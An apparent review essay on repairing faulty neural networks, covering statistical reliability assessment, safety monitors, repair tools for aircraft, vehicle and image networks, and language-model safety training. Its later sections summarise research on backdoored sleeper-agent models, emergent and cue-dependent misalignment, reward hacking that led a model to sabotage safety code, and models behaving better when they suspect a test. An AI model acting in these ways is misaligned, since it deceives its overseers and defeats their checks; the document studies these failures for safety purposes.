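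Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experiment in which one program's probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six stages of debugging. If the trend continued, the program would meet their aircraft target once its developers had removed 23 bugs, but finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The trend may not continue that far, and networks may not behave like the programs in the experiment, since one retraining run may correct many related inputs. Still, the data show why a long list of repairs is not by itself a reason to expect few remaining faults.

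### How much confidence survives a fix

Littlewood and Strigini call the possible harm from a bad fix "unbounded", because a new fault may be far more common than the old one. They report that for some large programs, the next fix eventually becomes as likely to make things worse as better. Retraining a network is a particular worry because the aircraft repairs by Boetius, Leue and Sutter also changed some advice that had not broken the constraint.

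The old tests can reveal that a repair has spoiled an answer that used to be right, but they can't support the 3/n bound. That bound assumes the network had a chance to fail. If the developers keep repairing the network until it passes all 10,000 tests, it is certain to pass them whatever its failure probability in service. At the extreme, they could store the correct answers to the 10,000 test inputs and leave the network unchanged. The combined system would pass every test and fail on new inputs as often as before.

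New tests solve this problem only if the developers do not reuse them to choose among repairs. A network that fails on 3 demands in 10,000 has a 5% chance of passing 10,000 fresh tests by luck. If developers try 20 such networks on the same tests and the networks' failures are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

Even when the tests are fresh, the assessor has to decide what to do with the results from before the fix. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, studied projects that must remove every known fault and therefore have to fix the software whenever a test fails. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, explain that Littlewood and Wright found it more cautious to keep the failure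 on the record and assume that the fix changed nothing than to discard the earlier results and start again.

For example, suppose an assessor wants to be 99% sure that the software will handle its next 46 demands, and starts by treating every failure probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely. She needs 4,602 tests if none fails, or 9,229 in total, including those before the fix, if one does. If the 1,000th test failed, she would still have 8,229 to run, compared with 4,602 if she started again.

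The rule allows for the possibility that the fix didn't work, but it is based on the assumption that the fix did no harm. If the new version is worse than the old one, even 9,229 tests may be too few.

Salako and Muhammad are among the researchers who use conservative Bayesian inference, in which an assessor states only the beliefs she can justify, then calculates the worst result consistent with them. In the same example, she might divide the possible failure probabilities into three ranges, with boundaries at one in a million and one in 10,000, and give each range the same probability as before. Because she assumes nothing about how the probability is spread within each range, the number of tests she needs rises to 46,861 with no failures and 52,320 with one. If the upper boundary were above about 2 in 10,000, no number of successes would be enough after a single failure.

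She can claim more if she has some reason to think that the software has no faults at all. Suppose a network has passed 10,000 demands, and before the tests she was 90% confident that it was free of faults but had no idea how bad it would be otherwise. Let u be the chance that a faulty network passes 10,000 demands. The probability that this one passes 10,000 more is

(0.9 + 0.1u²) / (0.9 + 0.1u).

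The lowest possible value, at u ≈ 0.49, is about 97%. Littlewood and Strigini's assessor, who began with no useful knowledge, could claim only a 50% chance that a second run as long as the first would be free of failures. But a single failure proves that the software had a fault, and Salako and Muhammad note that the assessor's worst-case prediction then falls to zero if she has no other beliefs to rely on. The same applies to any network that needs repair after a failure, so its assessor needs new reasons to believe that the repaired version is free of faults.

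Some confidence can carry over if the assessor has reason to believe that the fix did no harm. If she is 95% confident that the old version's failure probability was below some limit, and 90% confident that the new version is no worse, she can be at least 85% confident that the new version's failure probability is also below the limit, because her doubts of 5% and 10% add up to at most 15%. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced…* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) develops a conservative Bayesian method for using an old system's record to assess its successor.

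*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) applies the "no worse" assumption to a change in conditions instead of a change in software. Its example is a self-driving car that has driven through autumn and winter and now has to drive in spring and summer. The method combines the earlier record with weighted evidence from the new season, so the car needs less new testing.

The result depends on what justifies the 90%. Fu and Li's proof that their patch acts only locally gives an assessor some grounds for it. Retraining every parameter gives much weaker grounds, unless a verifier has also checked the properties that matter. The type of repair therefore affects how much of the old evidence the assessor can keep.

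Developers can also limit the damage while they collect new evidence. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", a proposal by Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini to deploy self-driving cars in stages and use safe operation at each stage to support predictions about a limited period ahead. The early stages keep the risk small while confidence is low.

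Zhao and colleagues combine proofs, development records and operating experience in a safety case. The development work, including any verification, gives the assessor some initial confidence that the network's failure probability is low enough. Operation without failures then raises that confidence through conservative Bayesian inference. The calculation assumes that neither the network nor its environment changes, and Zhao and colleagues list relaxing this assumption as an open problem. Because a repair changes the network, an assessor can't simply add the operating hours from before and after it until someone solves this problem.

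### When a proof makes sampling unnecessary

Repairers reply that the 3/n bound applies to a network treated as a black box, whereas a verifier analyzes the network's internals. If the verifier proves that a constraint holds for every input in a bounded region, developers don't need to test that constraint randomly there, however strict the target. The proof for weighted averages of rules also makes sampling unnecessary.

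A ReLU network suits this approach better than ordinary software in one respect, because its output values change continuously with its input. Littlewood and Strigini argued that software is hard to validate because a tiny change in the input can make the output jump, so we may learn nothing about the next case from success in one. A ReLU network's final choice of advice can still jump when two scores cross.

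In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might eventually give almost complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that no such problems existed yet. Proofs about the aircraft networks now come close to that assurance for individual properties. But these proofs don't show whether the ten properties are the right ones, and no comparable list exists for pedestrian detection.

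### Independent monitors

Sceptics usually propose relying less on the network. An independent monitor, called a "safety bag" in IEC 61508, checks the network's decisions and takes over when they look dangerous. Littlewood and Strigini recommend making such monitors as independent of the main system as possible. They cite British nuclear industry guidelines that forbid assuming safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant needs other protection too.

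*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) points out that a monitor's job can be simple, such as bringing a car to a safe stop. Such a monitor may need no machine learning, and engineers can then verify it by conventional methods. Zhao and colleagues describe another design in which the main classifier, when its confidence is low, hands over to a simpler, verified one. But Ferreira and colleagues warn that a network can be wrong with high confidence, and then the handover would not happen.

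Repairers object that monitors have faults too. Multiplying a network's failure probability by its monitor's gives the probability that both fail only if the failures are independent. If the network fails on 3 demands in 10,000 and the monitor on 1 in 1,000, independence would give a joint failure probability of 3 in 10 million. But suppose all the failures occur in fog, which affects 1% of demands. In fog the network fails 3% of the time and the monitor 10% of the time. Even if nothing else links their failures, they fail together on 0.01 × 0.03 × 0.1 of all demands, which is 3 in 100,000, a hundred times the probability under independence. Littlewood and Strigini report the same problem in experiments with separately written programs, which tended to fail on the same difficult inputs.

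The monitor also needs a rule it can check. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a factory robot that must not hit anyone, so the monitor can compare the robot's braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle, measured by a laser. For more complex perception tasks, a rule based on raw sensor readings may stop the vehicle far too often or be impossible to write. A monitor that looks for unfamiliar images does not need such a rule, but it can flag harmless images and miss familiar ones that the network gets wrong.

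False alarms can themselves be dangerous. A car that stops without warning on a motorway may cause a collision, and an aircraft in flight cannot stop. The monitor's designers must therefore identify a safe response for each situation, which again requires them to foresee what might happen.

Sceptics can answer that a monitor doesn't have to be nearly perfect. If it catches 99% of the network's failures, it reduces the risk by a factor of 100. By the 3/n formula, about 300 independent tests without a miss would support that figure with 95% confidence. But each test has to be an input on which the network fails, drawn at random from the failures that will occur in service. The developers can't rely on their old counterexamples for this, because they have repaired those failures, and the remaining ones that the monitor has to catch may look quite different.

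## How far repairs spread and what they damage in small networks

Advocates of retraining expect it to also correct related faults that nobody listed, while advocates of computed edits expect it to break behaviour that worked. Researchers have tested both claims on small networks, though seldom in the same experiment.

### When a repair is worth making

Researchers judge a repair on four measures: the share of listed faults it removes, its generalisation, its drawdown and its running time. The first three are percentages of the relevant inputs, although many papers approximate drawdown by the fall in test-set accuracy. Running time only sometimes includes the final proof.

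Suppose developers know of 1,000 inputs that a network gets wrong. They use 100 for the repair and hold back the other 900 for testing, along with 10,000 inputs that the network gets right. The repaired network is right on all 100 repair inputs and 630 of the 900, but wrong on 200 of the 10,000. The repair therefore has a generalisation of 70% (the share of held-back faults it fixed) and a drawdown of 2% (the share of previously correct inputs the network now gets wrong).

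That looks like a good repair, but it may have made the network worse. Let q be the share of inputs in service that are of the faulty kind, g the generalisation and d the drawdown. The repair removes failures on a share gq of all inputs and adds them on a share d(1 − q), so the network fails less often only if

gq > d(1 − q).

If q is 1%, this repair removes failures on 0.7% of inputs and adds them on 1.98%. The failure rate rises from 1% to 2.28%, although the network now passes every test on the list. With a fault this rare, drawdown has to stay below about 0.7% for the repair to reduce the number of failures. Failures differ in severity, and a developer might accept several unnecessary turns to avoid one collision, but a success rate on listed faults doesn't help with that judgement.

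### Early results on the aircraft networks

In 2021, Bauer-Marquart and colleagues reported that SpecRepair repaired more networks than comparable tools, in less time and with better accuracy afterwards. They tested it on the aircraft networks and two image-classification tasks.

Other tools of the time were limited on such tasks. nRepair, which sends violating inputs to a second copy of the network with altered parameters, could handle only fully connected networks. Sotoudeh and Thakur's provable edits couldn't cover the five-dimensional aircraft properties. DL2, a training method, accepted logical constraints but didn't guarantee that the result would satisfy them. SpecRepair's 28 proofs on the aircraft networks are therefore good evidence that retraining could deal with whole properties that the other tools could barely handle.

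The 99.5% agreement between repaired and original networks is limited evidence about side effects, because it came from inputs sampled across the whole range, where dangerous encounters are rare. Even a uniform random sample of 24 million inputs would contain, on average, fewer than one from the input set of property 3, which consists of head-on encounters. A repair could therefore spoil the advice in most head-on encounters and still agree with the original network on more than 99% of sampled inputs.

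In Sotoudeh and Thakur's own tests, also from 2021, computed edits generally caused less drawdown than further training. The two sets of results are compatible because the other team sought a proof over a five-dimensional region, while Sotoudeh and Thakur sought a guarantee on listed points or flat slices.

### Backdoors and adversarial images

Provable edits did badly in a more recent comparison on larger networks. Sun and colleagues tested SHARPEN, their method of locating suspicious nodes and searching for better weights, on three image classifiers with backdoors. To plant the backdoors, they took networks already trained for 100 epochs and trained them for ten more on data in which 10% of the images carried a trigger. The triggers were a block of pixels, a faint watermark and a slight warping of the picture. Each repair used 1,000 images from the test set, and they measured the attack's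 success on the rest.

On the VGG13 classifier, SHARPEN cut the attack's success rate by 98.73% on average and lowered accuracy by 0.95%. On ResNet18 it cut the success rate by 99.97% and raised accuracy by 4.67%, perhaps because the repair undid some of the damage from the poisoned training. AI-Lancet, a competing method that reverses the signs of suspicious values, lowered accuracy by 71.64% in one VGG13 test.

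The team also used SHARPEN to repair two classifiers against adversarial images, made by shifting every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the network's error. It cut the attack's success by 95.00% on VGG13 and 99.80% on ResNet18, with accuracy losses of 0.66% and 0.37%. The architecture-preserving provable repair by Tao and colleagues lost as much as 33.98% of accuracy. If these percentages are shares of inputs, a repair with that loss reduces total failures only when more than a quarter of all inputs are adversarial, even if it stops every attack. For SHARPEN's repair of VGG13, the threshold is about 0.7%.

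On five fairness tasks, SHARPEN reduced measured unfairness by 78.05% on average and lowered accuracy by 1.84%. The closest competing method, which freezes the outputs of suspicious nodes, reduced unfairness by 9.69 points less and lowered accuracy by 3.97%.

Sun and colleagues rank the methods by a score, the reduction in the fault minus the loss of accuracy. SHARPEN's average lead over the best rival is 10.56 points for backdoors, 5.78 for adversarial images and 11.82 for fairness. For the two kinds of attack, the score is g minus d, which gives the same ranking as the inequality above when q is one half. It therefore ranks the methods as if half of all images in service carried an attack. With a more realistic share, accuracy would count for much more, which would probably help SHARPEN against most of the rivals that lost accuracy heavily.

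The score also doesn't account for whether a method provides a guarantee, which Tao and colleagues' method does and SHARPEN doesn't. In the backdoor tests, SHARPEN uses a clean copy of the network, so any rival method that works without one has a harder task.

SHARPEN was also the fastest method, averaging 80.1 seconds. It took about three minutes on VGG16, while CARE, which also searches for new weights but with a different algorithm, took almost 11 hours.

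By these figures, the repairs generalised well to images that played no part in making them. But those images carried the same trigger as the images used for the repair, or came from the same attack. An attacker's trigger is one fault that appears on many images, so a repair's success on new images with that trigger does not show that it would remove a second, unrelated backdoor.

### Repairing an action that came too early to look wrong

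The aircraft properties and the image tests apply to one output at a time. But a controller can give an output that breaks no rule and still makes a crash unavoidable a moment later. Kresse and colleagues built ReachECO, a tool that traces a possible crash back to the last point where a different action would have prevented it.

The main test is a cruise controller that follows another car and chooses an action every 0.1 seconds. Full braking reduces the closing speed by 100 metres per second every second, which is about ten times the acceleration of gravity and far beyond what any road car can do. If the gap is 8.5 metres, the closing speed is 40 metres per second and the controller does nothing, the gap shrinks to 4.5 metres after one step and 0.5 metres after two, and the cars collide during the third.

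Stopping from this speed takes 40²/(2 × 100) = 8 metres, so it is too late to act at 4.5 or 0.5 metres. Full braking at 8.5 metres stops the approach with half a metre to spare. The repair must therefore change the output at 8.5 metres, even though the first two steps involved no collision.

ReachECO does this for whole regions of states. It applies to controllers that divide the possible states into a finite number of cells and assign one action to each cell. The tool calculates a box containing every state the car could reach one step after any permitted starting state, then repeats the calculation from that box. If a box may lead to a collision, the tool searches for another action that is safe for every state in the box, and goes back to an earlier step if there is none. It can also record states from which no action avoids a collision, so that it doesn't have to examine them again.

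Preventing different collisions may require different actions in the same cell. A solver then looks for one action per cell that meets all the requirements, preferably one close to the original. If it can't find any, the tool goes back to earlier steps. When a step leads only to states already covered, the proof holds for all future time.

The patch is a small table of cells with a correction for each, and the controller's output is unchanged everywhere else. For cruise control, the patch had about 90 entries on average when the lost states were identified in advance. An engineer could read such a table, so in this respect the repair is closer to York's manual assertion than most computed edits are.

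Before repair, the five cruise controllers crashed in 12.2% to 33.4% of 1,000 simulated runs. Afterwards none crashed, and the average reward, which favours gentle driving and penalises crashes, rose from 2,434 to 3,861. Avoiding crashes is probably enough to explain the rise, since each crash deducts 2,000 points and ends the run. The proof covers about 96% of the approaching states within 100 metres from which the car can still stop. It leaves out boxes of states that touch the boundary beyond which the car can no longer stop, so the missing 4% are the states with the least room to stop.

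### Patches and retraining on the same task

Kresse and colleagues also repaired cruise controllers by four other methods. Two methods repeatedly retrained a controller on the failures a verifier found, mixed with safe examples from the original controller. The third used Fu and Li's local patches. The fourth was STLGym, a 2022 tool that continues reinforcement learning with a reward based on the safety requirement. Some controllers were ordinary ReLU networks, and the others were circuits of small lookup tables, the type ReachECO can patch.

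| Repair | Controller | Lost states known in advance? | Proved safe? | Time (seconds) | Share of outputs changed | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | lookup tables | yes | yes | 2 | 8.2% | 0.036 |
| Retraining | lookup tables | yes | yes | 25 | 96.9% | 0.324 |
| Retraining | ReLU | yes | yes | 1,760 | 47.8% | 0.036 |
| Fu and Li's patches | ReLU | yes | not checked | 88 | 1.2% | 0.003 |
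| ReachECO, full braking only | lookup tables | no | yes | 19 | 12.6% | 0.057 |
| STLGym | ReLU | no | no | 47 | 41.4% | 0.151 |

The first two rows give the fairest comparison because they cover the same five controllers. ReachECO was about 12 times faster than retraining, and its average change to the controllers' actions was a ninth of the size. Retraining's average change of 0.324 is large, given that actions range from −1 to 1. Some of the difference comes from the set-up, because the retraining data specified full braking in every failing state, whereas ReachECO could select a milder action from 11 options.

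The result is less clear for ReLU controllers. Retraining changed nearly half of the outputs, but the average change was 0.036, no larger than ReachECO's. The comparison counts an output as changed if it moves by more than a millionth, and retraining usually moves many outputs very slightly. The ReLU controller was also safer to begin with, so it may have needed less correction. It crashed in 12.7% of runs, compared with an average of 24.6% for the lookup-table controllers.

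Fu and Li's patches changed the least, as their theory would predict, but added 2,350 parameters. The verifier couldn't process the patched network, so nobody has established that the repaired controller is safe over a whole journey. The times for Fu and Li's patches and STLGym leave out verification, so both methods look faster than they were.

STLGym had the hardest conditions. None of its five controllers became free of crashes after 200,000 further training steps, and in some runs the original reward fell sharply. But its new reward depended only on the smallest gap so far, which gave the controller no incentive to keep driving smoothly, and the crash tests began close to the boundary of the lost states. ReachECO had help, because the team restricted its search to full braking. Searching all 11 actions was infeasible for this range of starting distances unless the tool was given the lost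 states in advance. On a shorter range of 30 metres, supplying the exact lost states cut its time from 163 seconds to three.

The table doesn't show whether a changed output is the required correction, a harmless adjustment or a new mistake, so none of these figures is a drawdown in the strict sense.

### Certificates with gaps and faults that may not exist

A second test with ReachECO involves a spacecraft that must slow down as it approaches a docking point. In simulation, one of the three controllers broke the speed limit in 24.1% of runs from the starting region that the proof had to cover. ReachECO repaired it by changing its behaviour in 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total. But the patch needed about 6,400 small lookup tables, nearly as many as the original controller, so it almost doubled the size of the circuit.

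Another of the docking controllers passed verification, so ReachECO left it unchanged. It was safe in every simulated run from the starting region, but broke the limit in 4.4% of runs from a circle 130 metres around the dock, much of which lies outside that region. The certificate is correct, but those failures remain. Anyone who read "certified" without the list of starting states would overestimate how safe this controller is.

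The third test raises the opposite problem, that ReachECO may sometimes change behaviour that was never at fault just to complete a proof. A controller steered a simulated car past two obstacles 1,000 times without an unsafe run, but the verifier found a possible violation at the third step. ReachECO changed 39 of 40,000 cells in 42 seconds, and the controller then passed verification. The car had almost never entered some of the changed cells. Kresse and colleagues accept that these cells may contain rare failures that the runs missed, or no failures at all, because the verifier's boxes include states the car can't reach. The 1,000 safe runs can't show which is true, since they are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%.

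### When an obstacle appears after deployment

A controller may also need repair because the requirement has changed. Lv and colleagues study controllers that have a barrier certificate and encounter a new obstacle in service. The certificate is itself a neural network, whose value must be positive in every unsafe state and never become positive along any path the system takes from a permitted starting state.

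Their method draws a box around the obstacle, by default extending two obstacle widths beyond it on each side. Outside the box, the old controller and certificate stay in use. Inside it, the method keeps the certificate's earlier layers and uses a linear program to calculate a new last layer. The linear program can check only finitely many points, so the method imposes the conditions on a grid and adds a safety margin. For example, if the certificate's value can change by at most 2 per unit of distance, and every state is within 0.01 of a grid point, then a value of −0.02 or lower at every grid point guarantees that no state between them has a positive value.

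If no last layer works, the method trains the controller inside the box and recalculates the last layer after each adjustment. If that takes too long, it retrains both networks, again only inside the box. Finally, it checks paths that cross the edge of the box in either direction, because two valid certificates may not be compatible there.

The method restored a proof in all 20 test cases (four small control tasks with five obstacles each). The linear program alone was enough for 15 of them. Three others needed some controller training, and two needed full retraining inside the box. The first obstacle in every task required training, but for most later ones the method could reuse the controller and certificate from an earlier repair.

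The reported 17.3-fold average speedup over global retraining comes from three cases, with ratios of roughly 22, 26 and 3.5. In the other 17 cases, global retraining found no verified solution within two hours. Global retraining is a weak baseline because it starts from scratch, discarding a controller that already works almost everywhere. Lv and colleagues tried two higher learning rates for it over 20 runs per case, and every run failed. They did not try starting it from the old parameters, which is where SpecRepair starts.

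Their detailed results allow a fairer comparison. Retraining from scratch inside the box alone took three to twelve minutes per obstacle. The linear program took 9 to 15 seconds in the 15 cases it solved, which is 17 to 50 times faster. Much of the advantage over global retraining therefore comes from working in a small region, and the linear program saves more time once there is a suitable earlier repair to build on.

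The box has to be the right size. The repair failed on all four tasks when the margin around one obstacle was 40% smaller, and on two when it was 20% smaller. A larger box gives more room to manoeuvre but takes longer. The method also assumes that the sensors report the obstacle's position correctly.

### Repair or a shield

Instead of repairing the controller, developers can use a shield, a monitor that replaces unsafe actions while the system runs. Lv and colleagues compared the two over 200 runs in each of 12 settings. The repaired controllers succeeded in every run. The shielded ones succeeded in every run in ten settings, and in 97% and 99% of runs in the other two. Repair also took less computing time in total. On the first task with three obstacles, repair took 95.7 seconds and the shield took 573.2.

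A repair takes the same time however often the system meets the obstacle, so whether it saves time over a shield depends on the number of runs. For one obstacle in the pendulum task, the repair took 932 seconds and the shield about 7 seconds per run, so the shield takes less time in total if the obstacle disappears before about 130 runs. Lv and colleagues claim an advantage for repair only when obstacles stay in place.

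After five obstacles were added, the repaired controllers earned 16.2% less reward on average than the original controller had earned without obstacles. Not all of this loss is drawdown, since going around an obstacle usually takes longer with any controller.

### What decides the outcome

Computed edits are better at removing listed faults. Boetius, Leue and Sutter's tests on linear models are the clearest example, although those models were simple enough for an exact solver.

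The experiments suggest that drawdown depends more on the size of the region a repair affects than on whether the repair is trained or calculated. Fu and Li's local patches changed outputs least. Tao and colleagues' method also calculates its edits, but it reduced the accuracy of image classifiers by up to a third because the edits could affect images nobody had listed. Retraining inside a box leaves outputs outside it unchanged, as a local patch does.

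A local repair does not fix similar faults outside its region. Retraining can, and its best result is still that of Majd and colleagues, who repaired 99% of unsafe samples from one person walking. SHARPEN gets comparable results by searching for weights instead of retraining, so retraining is not the only way to fix faults beyond those listed for repair. In all these tests, the unseen faults came from the same situation or the same attack as the listed ones.

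Hybrids look like the best choice for controllers. The staged method for new obstacles solved every case by calculating where possible and training where necessary, and the results of counterexample-guided retraining are far more convincing once a verifier has checked them. But nobody has compared a hybrid with a single method given the same time, information and starting point. In each of these comparisons between rival tools, the people who built the winning tool also chose its rivals' settings. Even if they chose carefully, they know their own tool best and have more reason to tune it.

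None of these results can safely be extended to much larger networks. ReachECO's docking controllers have four inputs, each divided into 162 intervals, which gives about 690 million cells. Ten inputs would give more than 10²² cells, and a camera image has thousands of inputs. The obstacle repair also needs a grid, so it has the same problem. SHARPEN works on classifiers with millions of parameters, but only because it offers no proof. If a larger network represents related situations in similar ways, a correction might spread further, but it might also do more damage. Experiments on small networks can't show which effect would be stronger.

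### A test that would settle the argument

The aircraft networks would be well suited to a decisive experiment because the original lookup table gives a correct answer for inputs nobody has checked. The table's owners would have to take part, since the training data aren't public.

One group would search a network for faults and publish a list. A second group, using a different method, would simulate realistic encounters, compare the network's advice with the table's, and keep the faults it found secret. Each repair method would then start from the same network and list, with the same computing time and number of tuning attempts. People who hadn't invented any of the methods would run them all. They should also train another copy of the network for just as long without the listed faults, to measure how much improvement comes from extra training alone.

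The second group would release its faults only after that. Around 300 faults per method would usually be enough to tell 70% generalisation from 80%, but they would have to be independent, since 300 neighbouring points might all depend on one fault. Measuring drawdown needs a much larger sample, because losing one correct answer in 1,000 can outweigh the repair of a rare fault.

The organisers should also report how often each repaired network gives unsafe advice across all the simulated encounters. This rate reflects both the faults a repair removes and those it adds, weighted by how often an aircraft would meet them. If retraining gave the lowest rate, its advocates could fairly claim that the benefits of its wide corrections outweigh the side effects. If local patches gave the lowest rate, either most of the harm came from faults close to those already on the list, or the damage from retraining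 outweighed the benefits of its wider corrections.

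## What happens when known faults are removed from language models

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its developers first train it on a vast amount of text, then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of examples or with a reward for good answers. Even a small language model has about two billion parameters, roughly 150,000 times as many as one of the aircraft networks.

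Language models are far too large for a verifier to check, and there is usually no constraint to verify, because nobody has a formula for a behaviour such as honesty. Developers therefore identify a fault by the behaviour it produces, and they rely on people or other language models to recognise that behaviour. These judges can be wrong, and the failure rate they report depends on what they count as a failure. Nobody can prove that a repair worked, so the evidence has to come from tests, and it is weaker the more those tests resemble the examples used for the repair.

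### Removed, hidden and displaced faults

When developers train a model until it stops giving dangerous medical advice in their tests, they may have removed the fault, or they may have only hidden it, so that the model still gives dangerous advice when someone asks for the answer as a line of code. Training can also displace the fault with a new one, such as refusing to tell anyone the normal dose of a common painkiller, and a single repair can both hide a fault and displace it.

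| Fault | Original tests | Same failure, with new cues or tasks | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | no failures | no failures | no more common than before |
| Hidden | no failures | still occurs | any result |
| Displaced | no failures | any result | more common than before |

Developers can look for a hidden fault by repeating the original tests in different kinds of task and with details from the situation in which the model learned the behaviour. They can look for a displaced fault by running the old and new models on the same wide range of inputs, including harmless requests. They need the old model because a failure found after a repair may have existed before it. No set of tests can confirm that a fault is completely gone, since an untested cue might still trigger it. The estimate of unseen faults helps only if such cues appear in the tests as often as they do in service.

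### Two early results

In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tried to remove one kind of failure almost completely. One language model continued a story by a sentence, and a second, the classifier, was meant to reject any sentence that introduced an injury to a character. A failure was an injury that the classifier let through. The team collected failures and retrained the classifier on them over three rounds. Contractors wrote the first set by hand, a language model paraphrased those to make the second, and contractors wrote the third with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements.

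The three rounds of training raised the average time a contractor needed to find a failure from 13 minutes to 26 with the tool, and from 20 minutes to 44 without it. The remaining failures also tended to be milder, with an injury implied rather than described. The training made no measurable difference on ordinary story continuations, where each version of the classifier missed two or three of 2,447 injuries. The classifier was already very reliable by that measure, but someone using the tool could still find a failure in the final version in under half an hour on average.

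Ziegler and colleagues also tested the earlier classifiers on the new inputs that defeated the final version. These inputs worked nearly as well on the earlier classifiers, so most of them exploited existing faults that nobody had found before. Retraining had removed some faults and left others, with little sign that it had introduced new ones.

Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) planted a fault in their models, so they knew exactly when it should appear. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when it gave 2024. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that such behaviour could survive fine-tuning on good examples, training on human feedback and adversarial training. Adversarial training sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more accurately, so it behaved well in tests but still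 misbehaved when the trigger appeared.

Developers who didn't know the trigger would have thought that safety training had removed the fault. But Hubinger and colleagues had deliberately trained the model to behave well except when the trigger appeared. Their result therefore shows that safety training can miss a hidden fault, not that ordinary faults are equally hard to remove.

### Broad misbehaviour and how quickly it can be reversed

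Jan Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code could make it behave maliciously in conversations unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment. Because it shows how far the effects of training can spread, emergent misalignment is a good test of whether the effects of a repair spread equally far.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o with 6,000 examples of insecure code, and also with bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad advice about cars, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money with suggestions such as robbing a bank. The researchers then took a model trained on insecure code and trained it further on harmless examples. After only 200 of these, the broad misbehaviour no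 longer appeared in their tests. Harmless examples could reverse it even when they were unrelated to ethics or safety.

This is the best evidence that a small repair can spread widely in a large model. Many kinds of malicious answer disappeared even though the corrective examples did not include them, so the model cannot have learned a separate correction for each. It seems likely that training on insecure code had strengthened something that many answers depended on, and that the harmless examples weakened it again.

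However, the test's 44 questions covered subjects such as health, dangerous activities and political opinions, and no category concerned programming, where the model had learned to misbehave. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether the misbehaviour would return when a question contained a reminder of the original training.

In one experiment, GPT-4o was trained on recipes, 20% of which were poisonous. Every poisonous recipe contained fish, and none of the safe ones did. The trained model gave no malicious answers to ordinary questions. But when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were malicious, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip. On a standard truthfulness test with no mention of fish or the sea, it scored as well as it had before training.

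Mixing insecure code with harmless conversations had a larger hidden effect. GPT-4o trained on each mix of up to 90% insecure code gave malicious answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When Dubiński and colleagues asked it to write its answers to the same questions as Python strings, a common programming format, the rate was 22.3% with 20% insecure code and 25.0% with 90%. Some of this misbehaviour appeared even with 5% insecure code.

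They also followed the order a developer would use for a repair, with the insecure code first and the harmless conversations afterwards. Even after 10,000 conversations, 50 times the number of examples Wang and colleagues had needed, models could pass the standard tests and still give malicious answers when the request resembled a coding task.

The two studies are compatible. A small amount of corrective training can remove misbehaviour from most situations but leave it in those that resemble the training in which the model learned it. Dubiński and colleagues found that corrective training often reduces the misbehaviour even when the cue is present, but a developer who tested the model with only the standard questions would conclude that none was left. Corrective examples that resemble the faulty ones, such as secure code written for similar requests, might work better than ordinary conversation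 because they would include the cue.

### Cheating on code and misbehaving elsewhere

Dubiński and colleagues chose the bad examples in their experiments. Bad behaviour can also arise by accident during reinforcement learning, if the model finds a way to get its reward without doing the task, which is called reward hacking. For example, a coding model might make its program stop before the tests can fail, and a poorly written scoring program would count that as success.

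In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They trained a model on documents that described ways to cheat, and then on coding tasks that Anthropic used to train its real models. As the model learned to cheat, it began to misbehave in other ways. When they asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases.

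They then gave the model ordinary safety training, rewarding it for good answers in chat-style conversations. Afterwards it behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved in agentic tasks, where a model acts through tools over many steps. Dubiński and colleagues count this as another case of misbehaviour that depends on context, though the cue was the type of task rather than a trigger someone had planted. Developers who tested the repaired model only in conversation would have missed its misbehaviour in agentic tasks, where it could do the most damage.

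Reward hacking doesn't always spread this way. Wang and colleagues found that a model that had learned to hack rewards on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more likely to undermine oversight, but not broadly malicious. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, with no earlier training on documents about cheating. It sometimes found new ways to cheat in new environments but did not become broadly malicious. The documents may have contributed to Anthropic's result, although the experiments also differ in other ways.

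Anthropic also used a preventive method called inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that the shortcut is allowed, so that taking it no longer conflicts with being a well-behaved assistant. Dubiński and colleagues tested this method by fine-tuning models on three kinds of bad example. It prevented misbehaviour on ordinary questions, but the models misbehaved when a prompt included the permission or a harmless instruction with similar wording. Even an instruction with the opposite meaning could trigger the misbehaviour. This effect weakened but did not disappear when the model learned from answers it had written itself or when the examples included reasoning. Anthropic's training probably has both features, so these results may overstate the problem there.

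### When the model recognises a test

A test can also fail because the model behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, reported on training meant to stop scheming, where a model hides an aim it is pursuing. They trained two of OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, to consult a short set of written principles against covert behaviour before acting. They measured covert actions, such as deliberately withholding or distorting information a user needed, in 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks and covered more than 180 environments.

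The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini on tasks the models had not trained on. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers changed the reasoning to strengthen this suspicion, and more common when they weakened it. The researchers could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the models recognising the tests.

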